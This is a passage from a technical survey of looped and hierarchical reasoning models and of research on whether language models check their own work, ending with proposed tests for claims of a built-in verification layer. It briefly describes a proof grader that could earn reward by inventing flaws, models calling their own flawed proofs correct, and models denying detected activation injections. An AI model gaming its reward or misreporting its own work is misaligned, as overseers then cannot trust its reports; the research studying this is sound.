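The looped model compares less favourably with an ordinary model trained with similar compute. Geiping and colleagues estimate that each training token took about as much compute as in an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. Over 800 billion tokens, that is roughly the compute needed to train OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 scored 62% to 66% on the same test. Its training data was also more carefully selected, so the gap doesn't measure the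 effect of looping alone. According to *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), extra loops still don't reliably improve such models.

### Compared with written reasoning

The looped model's GSM8K scores can't be used to compare loops with written reasoning, because the worked examples led the model to write out its steps as well. Coconut allows a more direct comparison, since each hidden vector takes one forward pass, just as a written token does. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1% with about 8 passes per problem, while written reasoning scored 42.9% with 25. When Hao and colleagues trained the written version to skip its early steps, its accuracy fell quickly, so Coconut was more accurate for the same number of passes.

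CODI, a related method that trains a model's vectors to replace its own written reasoning, closed the gap in tests by Aswal and colleagues, scoring 41.8% on GSM8K compared with 41.9% for written reasoning. So in GPT-2, hidden vectors can work as well as short written solutions. But these experiments do not show whether vectors could replace the thousands of tokens that leading models write on much harder problems.

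### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Some networks also have levels built in. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network with 27 million parameters and two modules, both small transformers. They assign "slow, abstract planning" to one module and fast, detailed computation to the other. With $x$ as the puzzle, $z_L$ as the fast module's state and $z_H$ as the slow module's, one cycle is

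$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \;\; \text{($T$ times)}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \;\; \text{(once)}$$

The slow state stays fixed while the fast one changes. In the published experiments, $T$ is 2 and the cycle runs twice in each pass. The network then produces a complete solution from the slow state. An outer loop keeps both states and repeats the pass up to 16 times. Training corrects the network after every pass.

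Wang and colleagues trained separate networks on hard Sudokus, mazes and the ARC-AGI benchmark, with about 1,000 examples of each. The mazes are 30 by 30 squares, with shortest paths of more than 110 steps. In ARC-AGI, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The table also includes an ordinary transformer of the same size, without the outer loop, and the later Tiny Recursive Model.

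| Benchmark | Ordinary transformer | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Hard Sudokus | 0.0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 0.0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the mazes, but it had no special training on these puzzles. The hierarchical model needed 3.8 million training puzzles to come close to a perfect score on Sudoku.

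The comparison with the ordinary transformer changes the modules and the outer loop together, so it can't show which of them helped. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, separated them in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first confirmed that the model works on hidden tasks, with 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It then changed one part at a time:

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, while keeping the outer loop, cost at most about 5 percentage points. The hierarchical version also used more computation, which may explain part of that difference.
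- Allowing one repetition of the outer loop, compared with none, added 13 points. Eight loops doubled the score of a single one.
- A model trained with up to 16 loops scored over 15 points higher than one trained without repetition, even when both ran only once in the test. The loop therefore helped mainly during training.
- Training only on the example pairs from the tasks in the test, without 560 other tasks, still gave 31%.

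ARC Prize also found that the network receives a task's identification number along with the new grid, rather than the task's example pairs. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to each number, so it can't attempt a task whose number is new. Wang and colleagues replied that showing the examples had worked well in earlier versions with more data, but that the numbers worked much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not test this.

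*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters, or 5 million in the Sudoku version. It still keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets them as a draft solution and working notes, with no hierarchy between them. On Sudoku, going back to two separate networks lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. Keeping only one state lowered it to 71.9%, and splitting the notes into several states to 77.6%. The largest drop, to 56.5%, came from restoring the original training shortcut, which corrects only the last update of each module.

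The original model could still have learned to use its slow module for planning, even if other designs score as well. Wang and colleagues found that after training, the slow state varied along many more dimensions than the fast one, as in higher areas of the mouse brain, but they describe this evidence as correlational. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) altered the states directly in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. On Sudoku, freezing the slow state after the first pass lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. On mazes, inserting the fast state from another maze from the fifth pass onward reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Inserting the other maze's slow state had little effect until the final pass.

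So the slow module held the developing solution in one task and the fast module held it in the other, which doesn't fit a fixed division into planner and worker. It also doesn't meet the fifth condition, because the slow state in the Sudoku network held a draft of the whole grid rather than a subgoal, and that draft improved from pass to pass.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the answer often becomes correct suddenly at one pass rather than improving gradually. They also found that the model can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, which is trivial to solve by applying the rules.

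## What is known about models checking their own work

A solver that compared its finished Sudoku with the rules would notice two 7s in the same row. Language models often appear to make checks like this. They write "let me verify that", or they revise an answer when a user asks whether they are sure. The term self-critique covers at least four different processes:

- **Prompted review:** a user or program asks the model to look over its answer and correct it.
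- **Learned checking:** the model tests a result in its written reasoning without being asked, because training has made it likely to do so.
- **Internal signal:** the model's activations differ depending on whether its answer is right.
- **Separate verifier:** another model or a program judges the answer.

Writing about checking an answer, having internal evidence of an error, and correcting the error don't always occur together. A model can write "let me verify that" and then repeat its mistake, and its activations can contain evidence of an error that it never corrects.

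### Early failures of prompted review

By 2023, several papers had reported large gains from asking a model to review its answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. A program compared each answer with the key and stopped the revisions as soon as the model was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. When the model had to judge its own answers, one round of review lowered its score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

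GPT-4 also did worse after review. On 200 school-level maths problems from GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. A simple formula shows why review is risky for an accurate model. If $a$ is the accuracy before review, $f$ the share of wrong answers it fixes and $s$ the share of right answers it spoils, then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a + (1-a)f - as$$

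When a model starts at 95.5% accuracy, a review that corrects half of its wrong answers still lowers accuracy if it makes more than about 2.4% of its right answers wrong.

The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the prompt told it to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify and explain its answer. Huang and colleagues also point out that a model could use the extra computation that review requires to make independent attempts instead. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

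Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's critiques of its own answers with those of a program that always judges correctly. They gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds on each of 100 problems of four kinds. These were the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24; graph colouring, in which no two linked nodes may have the same colour; Blocksworld; and the disguised version of Blocksworld.

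| Problem | GPT-4 alone | With its own critique | With a correct program | Repeated attempts, no feedback, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6–10% | 9% |

GPT-4's performance on graph colouring fell sharply when it checked its own work, because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It then replaced good solutions with worse ones until it ran out of rounds. In ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans, and its critiques helped.

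In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, and the program stopped it once a solution was correct. This worked about as well as detailed feedback on most of the problems, so Stechly and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the program's verdicts. They give little weight to an exception, Blocksworld, where accuracy was 87% when the feedback named the first error and 60% when it indicated only that the plan was wrong.

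These results describe models from 2023. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) returns to planning, but has the model check that the preconditions of each action in its plan hold in the current state, for example that nothing is on top of the block it is about to lift. This gives the model a procedure for finding errors, which a general request to look for problems does not.

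### Training models to correct themselves

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to report a clear gain from models reviewing their own work without outside feedback. Its method, SCoRe, trains a model on two attempts at each problem. Between attempts, the model is told that there might be an error, but not whether there is one.

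Training has two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the model would have written before training. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Without these measures, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition-style maths problems. The middle row gives results after ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions.

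| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. They show that SCoRe turned a loss of 11.2 points into a gain of 4.4 mainly because the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, while it corrected only slightly more wrong answers. On programming tasks, for which Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, corrections of wrong answers rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems.

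Self-correction also helped more than extra independent attempts. With 32 solutions per maths problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent, and by 10.5 points when half were revisions.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to backtrack without a separate correction stage. In some of these models, the sentences that backtrack are among those that most influence the answer.

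*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model trained only to verify its own answers became about as good at solving problems as one trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions. This suggests that verifying and solving require many of the same abilities.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions for five rounds, using checks to filter them. Without a filter, the model's accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 45.5% to 41.4%. Keeping only solutions with correct answers raised it to 46.2%, and also checking the reasoning raised it to 51.2%. In the first round, about a third of the solutions with correct answers failed at least one check on their reasoning. The result shows that checking helps during training, but the trained model may not check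 anything when it answers a question.

A model's verdict can also be correct even when its explanation doesn't support it. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model without verification training marked a wrong answer of 6 as incorrect, then explained that the correct answer was 6. Anyone scoring only the verdict would count this as a successful check.

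### A model that grades its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) addresses this problem for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers then trained a language model to match these scores. The model could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing a flaw to justify it, so they trained another grader to check whether the reported flaws were real.

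The model that wrote the proofs was a poor judge of them at first. It tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. Shao and colleagues therefore made it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both. For a response in the required format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it describes the flaws accurately, it earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

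The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The model reached these scores with extensive written checking, spread over many separate runs. It started with 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 assessments of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 assessments.

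A smaller experiment better isolates the value of the model's judgment. The model attempted each of a set of Olympiad-level problems 32 times, and the proofs it rated highest were much better than the average attempt. The extra attempts can't explain this, because the ratings only selected among existing proofs. However, the project's own grader scored the proofs, and it could miss some of the same errors as the model.

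### The same error in someone else's text

A model may be able to correct an error and still leave it in its own answer. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by inserting the same error into either the user's message or the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the wrong answer, 3, is given either by the user or in the model's reply. The model corrected the user but ended its own reply without a correction.

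Tsui calls the difference the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when errors are in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, on tasks from simple sums to multi-step maths. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

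The proposed cause is the fine-tuning data. People prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In five common datasets, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning with corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on maths even though most of the examples were not about maths, so it had apparently learned when to correct itself rather than how to do maths.

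Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Tsui also intervened inside two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, Tsui computed the average difference between its activations when the error was in the user's text and when it was in the model's own. Shifting the activations along this direction, toward the case where the error was the user's, made the models correct their own errors more often. Shifting them in random directions mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in another way.

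Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. When models saw mistakes they had actually made, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The two versions also differ in more than who made the error, since a model starts a new reply when it responds to a user.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They altered steps in the written reasoning of open models, and even models not trained in long reasoning often recovered. Models may correct themselves more readily in the middle of a solution than after stating an answer. That would reconcile the two results, but it needs a direct test.

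### Signals of correctness in the activations

Reasoning models often reach several candidate answers before they settle on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six such models to predict from the activations whether each candidate was correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths, the probe ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on school-level maths scored only 56% on logic puzzles, so it was not detecting a general sign of correctness.

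Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning at the first candidate answer with an estimated 85% chance of being correct. The model wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the model has information about whether its answers are correct but doesn't use it efficiently.

In this experiment, the program used the signal. Nobody changed the signal to see whether the model would stop, continue or revise its answer. The probe might also rely partly on how easy a problem looks, since models get easy problems right more often.

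In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did change such a signal. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option for declining to answer. To steer the model, they used the difference between its activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining and its activations on questions where that preference was weak. Steering towards high confidence made the model decline less often, and steering the other way made it decline more often.

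This is causal evidence that something related to confidence affects whether the model answers. But the researchers selected the questions partly by how likely the model was to decline, so the steering vector may also push the model towards or away from declining. The experiment also concerns a decision the model makes before there is an answer to check.

### A verification mechanism in a small model

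Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, traced how a network checks its own answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it tries 40 − 14 − 20, 40 + 14 − 20 and so on. After each attempt it writes either "not 28" or, as for 40 × 14 / 20, "this works".

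The check appears to work in three steps:

1. When the model has written a result, attention heads mostly in the first half of the network look back at the target in the prompt.
2. If the two match, the heads activate parts of later feed-forward blocks that promote words such as "success".
3. The model writes "this works" and stops searching.

Lee and colleagues found that 33 of 576 attention heads put substantial weight on the target when the model reached it. Switching off three of them made the model reject nearly all the correct solutions in 300 test cases and keep searching. Switching off random heads did not have this effect. When they instead switched off the parts that promote "success", the model became less certain but still usually accepted the solution, so those parts aren't the whole mechanism.

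In this case the model demonstrably uses the signal, but the test measured only whether it stops accepting correct solutions. In separate examples, steering also made it accept wrong ones. Other sets of heads could disable the check too, and Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the complete circuit.

The check is also unusually easy because the prompt contains the number that the result has to match, unlike the prompt for a proof or a travel plan. In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters playing the same game, the researchers had to switch off 351 heads to disrupt the check, and the model usually recovered. It first marked the correct solution as wrong, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. A second, written check can therefore make up for a failed one inside the network.

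### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

To check its work without writing anything, a network would need some access to its own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such access in Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection:

1. Record the activations that a word such as "bread" produces, and subtract the average for other words.
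2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream while the model answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards answering yes.

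Another experiment is closer to checking one's work. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model was more likely to accept it as intended. Its report therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. However, the model was judging whether it had intended the word, not whether an answer was correct.

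The ability is unreliable. Opus 4.1 failed in most trials, and when it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. Lindsey also warns that models may invent details in these reports, such as how an injected thought feels.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found part of the mechanism that Gemma 3 27B uses to detect an injected vector. Some features respond to the vector and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model deny the injection. Before fine-tuning, the model claimed an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Another open model first detected injections reliably after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

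Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, Gemma detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) similarly found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections even though the logit lens showed signs of detection before the last layers. A prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

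### Which kinds of checking have causal support

A check has causal support if changing it changes what the model does next. This support is clearest for separate verifiers, because researchers can replace the verifier and leave everything else unchanged, as Stechly and colleagues did with GPT-4. Learned checking in written reasoning also has good support. Training on corrections makes models recover from more errors, and adding a single "Wait" can trigger a correction that would not otherwise have happened.

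Prompting a model to review its work certainly changes its answers, but in the early tests it often made them worse. Such review is not a dependable check unless the model has been trained to recognize when to keep its original answer.

The evidence that models use internal signals to check their work is stronger for some tasks than for others. Lee and colleagues switched off certain attention heads in a small model and found that it needed them to recognise a match with a number in its prompt. Concept injection experiments show that a model's activations can affect its reports about itself, but they don't involve judging an answer. A harder task is to work out internally that the reasoning is wrong and revise the answer before writing it. The evidence that models do this comes mainly from probes, and nobody has shown that the models use the signals the probes detect.

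## What a claim of a built-in critique or verification layer would have to show

A developer who says that a model has a built-in checking layer is claiming that an identifiable part of the system receives an answer, evaluates it and thereby changes what the model does next. This is a stronger claim than that the model often corrects itself. A model may also do better because it writes more, because an outside program tests its code, or because it makes fewer mistakes initially, so evidence for a checking layer has to rule out these explanations.

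### Claims from 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.7 "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back". Anthropic supported this with feedback from early testers and charts of benchmark scores, but did not identify a component that does the verifying or report how many errors the model catches. The claim is about behaviour, so a model that writes and runs a test for its own code would satisfy it. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (Axios, 2026) described this as "a new ability to double-check its own work", which sounds more like a separate faculty. For the next version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic described a feature in which verification is a step in a workflow. The feature plans a large coding task, runs hundreds of agents in parallel and then verifies the results.

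Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, add a component called Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters, to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Gnosis reads the model's final-layer activations and attention patterns and estimates the probability that the answer is correct, but it doesn't fix wrong answers.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes an architecture with built-in verification. The network takes a context and a candidate prediction and returns a number, the energy, which is lower when the two fit better. To make a prediction, the network starts from a rough guess, such as random noise, and adjusts it step by step to lower the energy. The verification component is easy to identify, but it measures how well a prediction fits the context, and a fluent false statement could fit well.

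### Six tests

| Test | Rival explanation it excludes | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the component and what it receives and returns | the model only writes about checking, or an outside program does the work | the weights and the system's design |
| Show that it separates right from wrong answers on unseen tasks | it responds to difficulty, length or a familiar topic | its verdicts |
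| Remove it | the network computes the signal but doesn't use it | the weights, or a switch from the developer |
| Plant errors | the model just makes fewer errors | ordinary access, ideally with control over the start of the reply |
| Spend the same compute on more samples and a vote | any extra computation would help as much | ordinary access and token counts |
| Let outsiders repeat the work | the developer chose favourable tasks, prompts or graders | whatever the repeated test needs |

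### Finding the component

Asking a model whether it has a verification layer doesn't help. A model without one could still describe a "verification module" because its training data contains similar descriptions or because the developer's instructions mention one. Concept injection experiments show that a model's reports sometimes depend on its activations, but those reports are unreliable. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), researchers are still trying to determine how far this capacity goes. Noticing one injected word is also much easier for a model than describing how its own network is built.

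A written check is not much better as evidence. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed one condition in maths problems so that the obvious method gave a wrong answer, then had small models check their own solutions. In 83% of 41 such checks, the model discussed the changed condition and still approved a solution that misused it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each mowing, but only after the first four. The model copied this condition correctly, then accepted a solution that paid her for every mowing.

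Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for features that become active before the model writes about an error. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B went off topic and then corrected itself. Some features were active throughout the off-topic text. Others stayed low until the correction approached, then rose and peaked just after it began. The features active throughout the off-topic text are better candidates for an error detector, but their timing alone doesn't show that the correction depends on them.

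### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A single accuracy figure is little evidence that a checker works. If 95% of a model's answers are right, a checker that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time. The developer has to report both the share of wrong answers that the checker flags and the share of right answers that it flags by mistake.

Ghasemabadi and Niu measured how often Gnosis scored a right answer above a wrong one; guessing would do so 50% of the time. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figure was 95% on competition maths, 87% on trivia and 80% on academic questions. A simpler probe reached 86%, 71% and 69%. Gnosis therefore extracts information about correctness, but how much depends on the subject. On maths answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92% by reading the answers, compared with 85% for Gnosis.

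These rates also change when the developer improves the model that writes the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 verifiers with 15 generators and finds that verifiers miss a larger share of strong generators' errors than of weak generators' errors. A strong model tends to carry an early mistake consistently through to the end, without the contradictions often found in weak models' answers. A verifier tested on one model may therefore do worse on a stronger successor.

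### Removing the component

A model's activations can contain a signal that separates right from wrong answers without the model using it, just as some models encode a coming rhyme at the line break without using it there. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, a probe could read from the activations that an answer was probably wrong. But picking the attempt with the lowest error score worked no better than picking at random, and asking the model to revise the answers the probe flagged lowered accuracy by 3%. Even a perfect trigger for revision raised accuracy by only 1%. Editing the signal in the activations didn't improve the reasoning.

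If removing the component reduces error correction, the developer still has to show that the removal didn't just damage the network generally, by removing random parts of the same size for comparison and testing unrelated skills. Lee and colleagues included the random control when they disabled a check by switching off three attention heads. The same heads had a weaker effect before the model was trained on the game, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for another.

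If removing an activation has no effect, the model may still use the information it carried. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that the activation at one position in Gemma 3 27B was sufficient for the model to detect errors, yet removing it changed nothing because another position carried the same information. The developer would have to remove both to test whether the model relies on that information.

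This test is needed whatever a component is called. For example, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model performed almost as well when ARC Prize replaced its two named modules with an ordinary transformer.

### Planting errors

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that training a model to check answers can improve its first answers. A higher score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model checks anything when it answers. Planting an error in the model's draft rules out better first answers as the explanation, because every version of the model then starts from the same mistake.

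The tester should count detections and repairs separately. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can fix an error it never flagged if it solves the problem again. Planting correct answers in an unusual form would also show how often the checker rejects them.

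Artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so Tsui used three sets of errors, ranging from wrong answers on trivial sums to real mistakes by language models in long solutions. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct inserted mistakes. The training brought no significant improvement even on simple tasks, and models often repeated their own mistakes even after catching them. The best test of a claimed layer would use the same model's own past errors.

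### Whether the layer is worth its cost

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its checker flags 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones, which looks like a good result. The model then revises every flagged answer. Revision fixes 30% of the flagged errors and spoils 40% of the flagged right answers:

$$70 + (0.30 \times 24) - (0.40 \times 7) = 70 + 7.2 - 2.8 = 74.4$$

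Accuracy rises from 70% to 74.4%, but checking and revising use extra compute. If a majority vote among several independent answers to each question gives 76% with the same compute, the layer isn't worth having for this purpose.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that the checker flags:

| False-alarm rate | Right answers flagged | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
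|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 77.2% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 75.8% |
| 10% | 7 | 2.8 | 74.4% |
| 20% | 14 | 5.6 | 71.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 8.4 | 68.8% |

To match the vote, the checker has to flag no more than about 4% of the right answers. If it flags more than about 26% of them, the model would do better without it. Catching more errors helps little, because revision fixes few of the errors the checker finds. If the checker found all 30 errors and still flagged 7 right answers, accuracy would be 76.2%, barely better than voting.

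The same checker could be more useful as a filter. If the system withheld the 31 flagged answers, 63 of the remaining 69 would be right, or 91.3%. But voting can also be a filter if the system answers only when enough samples agree. A fair comparison would therefore give the checker and voting the same compute and have them answer the same share of questions.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, made this comparison on graduate-level science questions. Their verifier rewrites an answer as a series of steps and has language models judge each one. It wrote about as many tokens per question as eight ordinary attempts. When each method answered 35% of the questions, the verifier was right 87.6% of the time and voting 82.9%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 points, so the study doesn't establish which is more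 accurate.

They also looked at why the verifier declined to answer. In a separate run, 52 of the 88 problems that finished without a technical error ended before any judge saw them, because the system had not put the answer into the required form. Counting those refusals as detected errors would credit the verifier with checks it never made.

In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, checking improved accuracy only when a larger model did it. Small models answered each maths question four times, and a checker could overrule the majority answer. When a model checked its own answers, accuracy on three benchmarks fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 percentage points compared with the majority vote. When the larger model gpt-oss-120b did the checking with the same prompt, accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. The researchers did not test the larger model answering alone, or a vote among eight answers, which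 would have taken about as much computation or more.

They attribute the failure of self-checking to how little evidence an approval provides. On one benchmark, an approval had to be more than 32.4 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one to justify overruling a three-to-one vote. When the model checked itself, an approval was only 1.6 times as likely. The checker in the invented example approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.5. By this standard, it could settle a tie but shouldn't overrule a clear majority.

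Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, started from a vote among 16 answers and collected eight more responses from the same model, which rarely agreed with each other on a different answer. They then had the model write programs instead, and ran them. Overruling the vote whenever at least six of the eight results agreed on another answer fixed 2.59 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. Using a stronger second model as the checker fixed more errors, but the combination was not clearly better than the stronger model alone. A developer should therefore also report how well the checker answers the questions on its own.

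Voting isn't always a strong alternative. If a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that this happens on many hard science questions, so the developer has to test voting and the checker on the same questions.

### Mistakes that generator and checker share

A checker that uses the same weights as the generator has learned from the same data, so it may misread a question in the same way and repeat the error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To find out whether they were lenient with all answers, the researchers had each model judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient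 each judge was and how easy each error was to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it.

Hiding the answer didn't solve the problem, because when the models answered the question afresh, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A better method was to turn the disagreement between two answers into a narrow question about the image and use the observation to choose between them. In a first test, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

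Using a different model as the checker reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

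In the invented example, shared errors could remove nearly all of the gain. Suppose the developer measured the 80% detection rate on other models' mistakes, and the checker catches only 12 of the 30 errors its own model makes. Revision then fixes 3.6 answers and spoils 2.8, so accuracy rises only from 70% to 70.8%.

### Checkers that training can exploit

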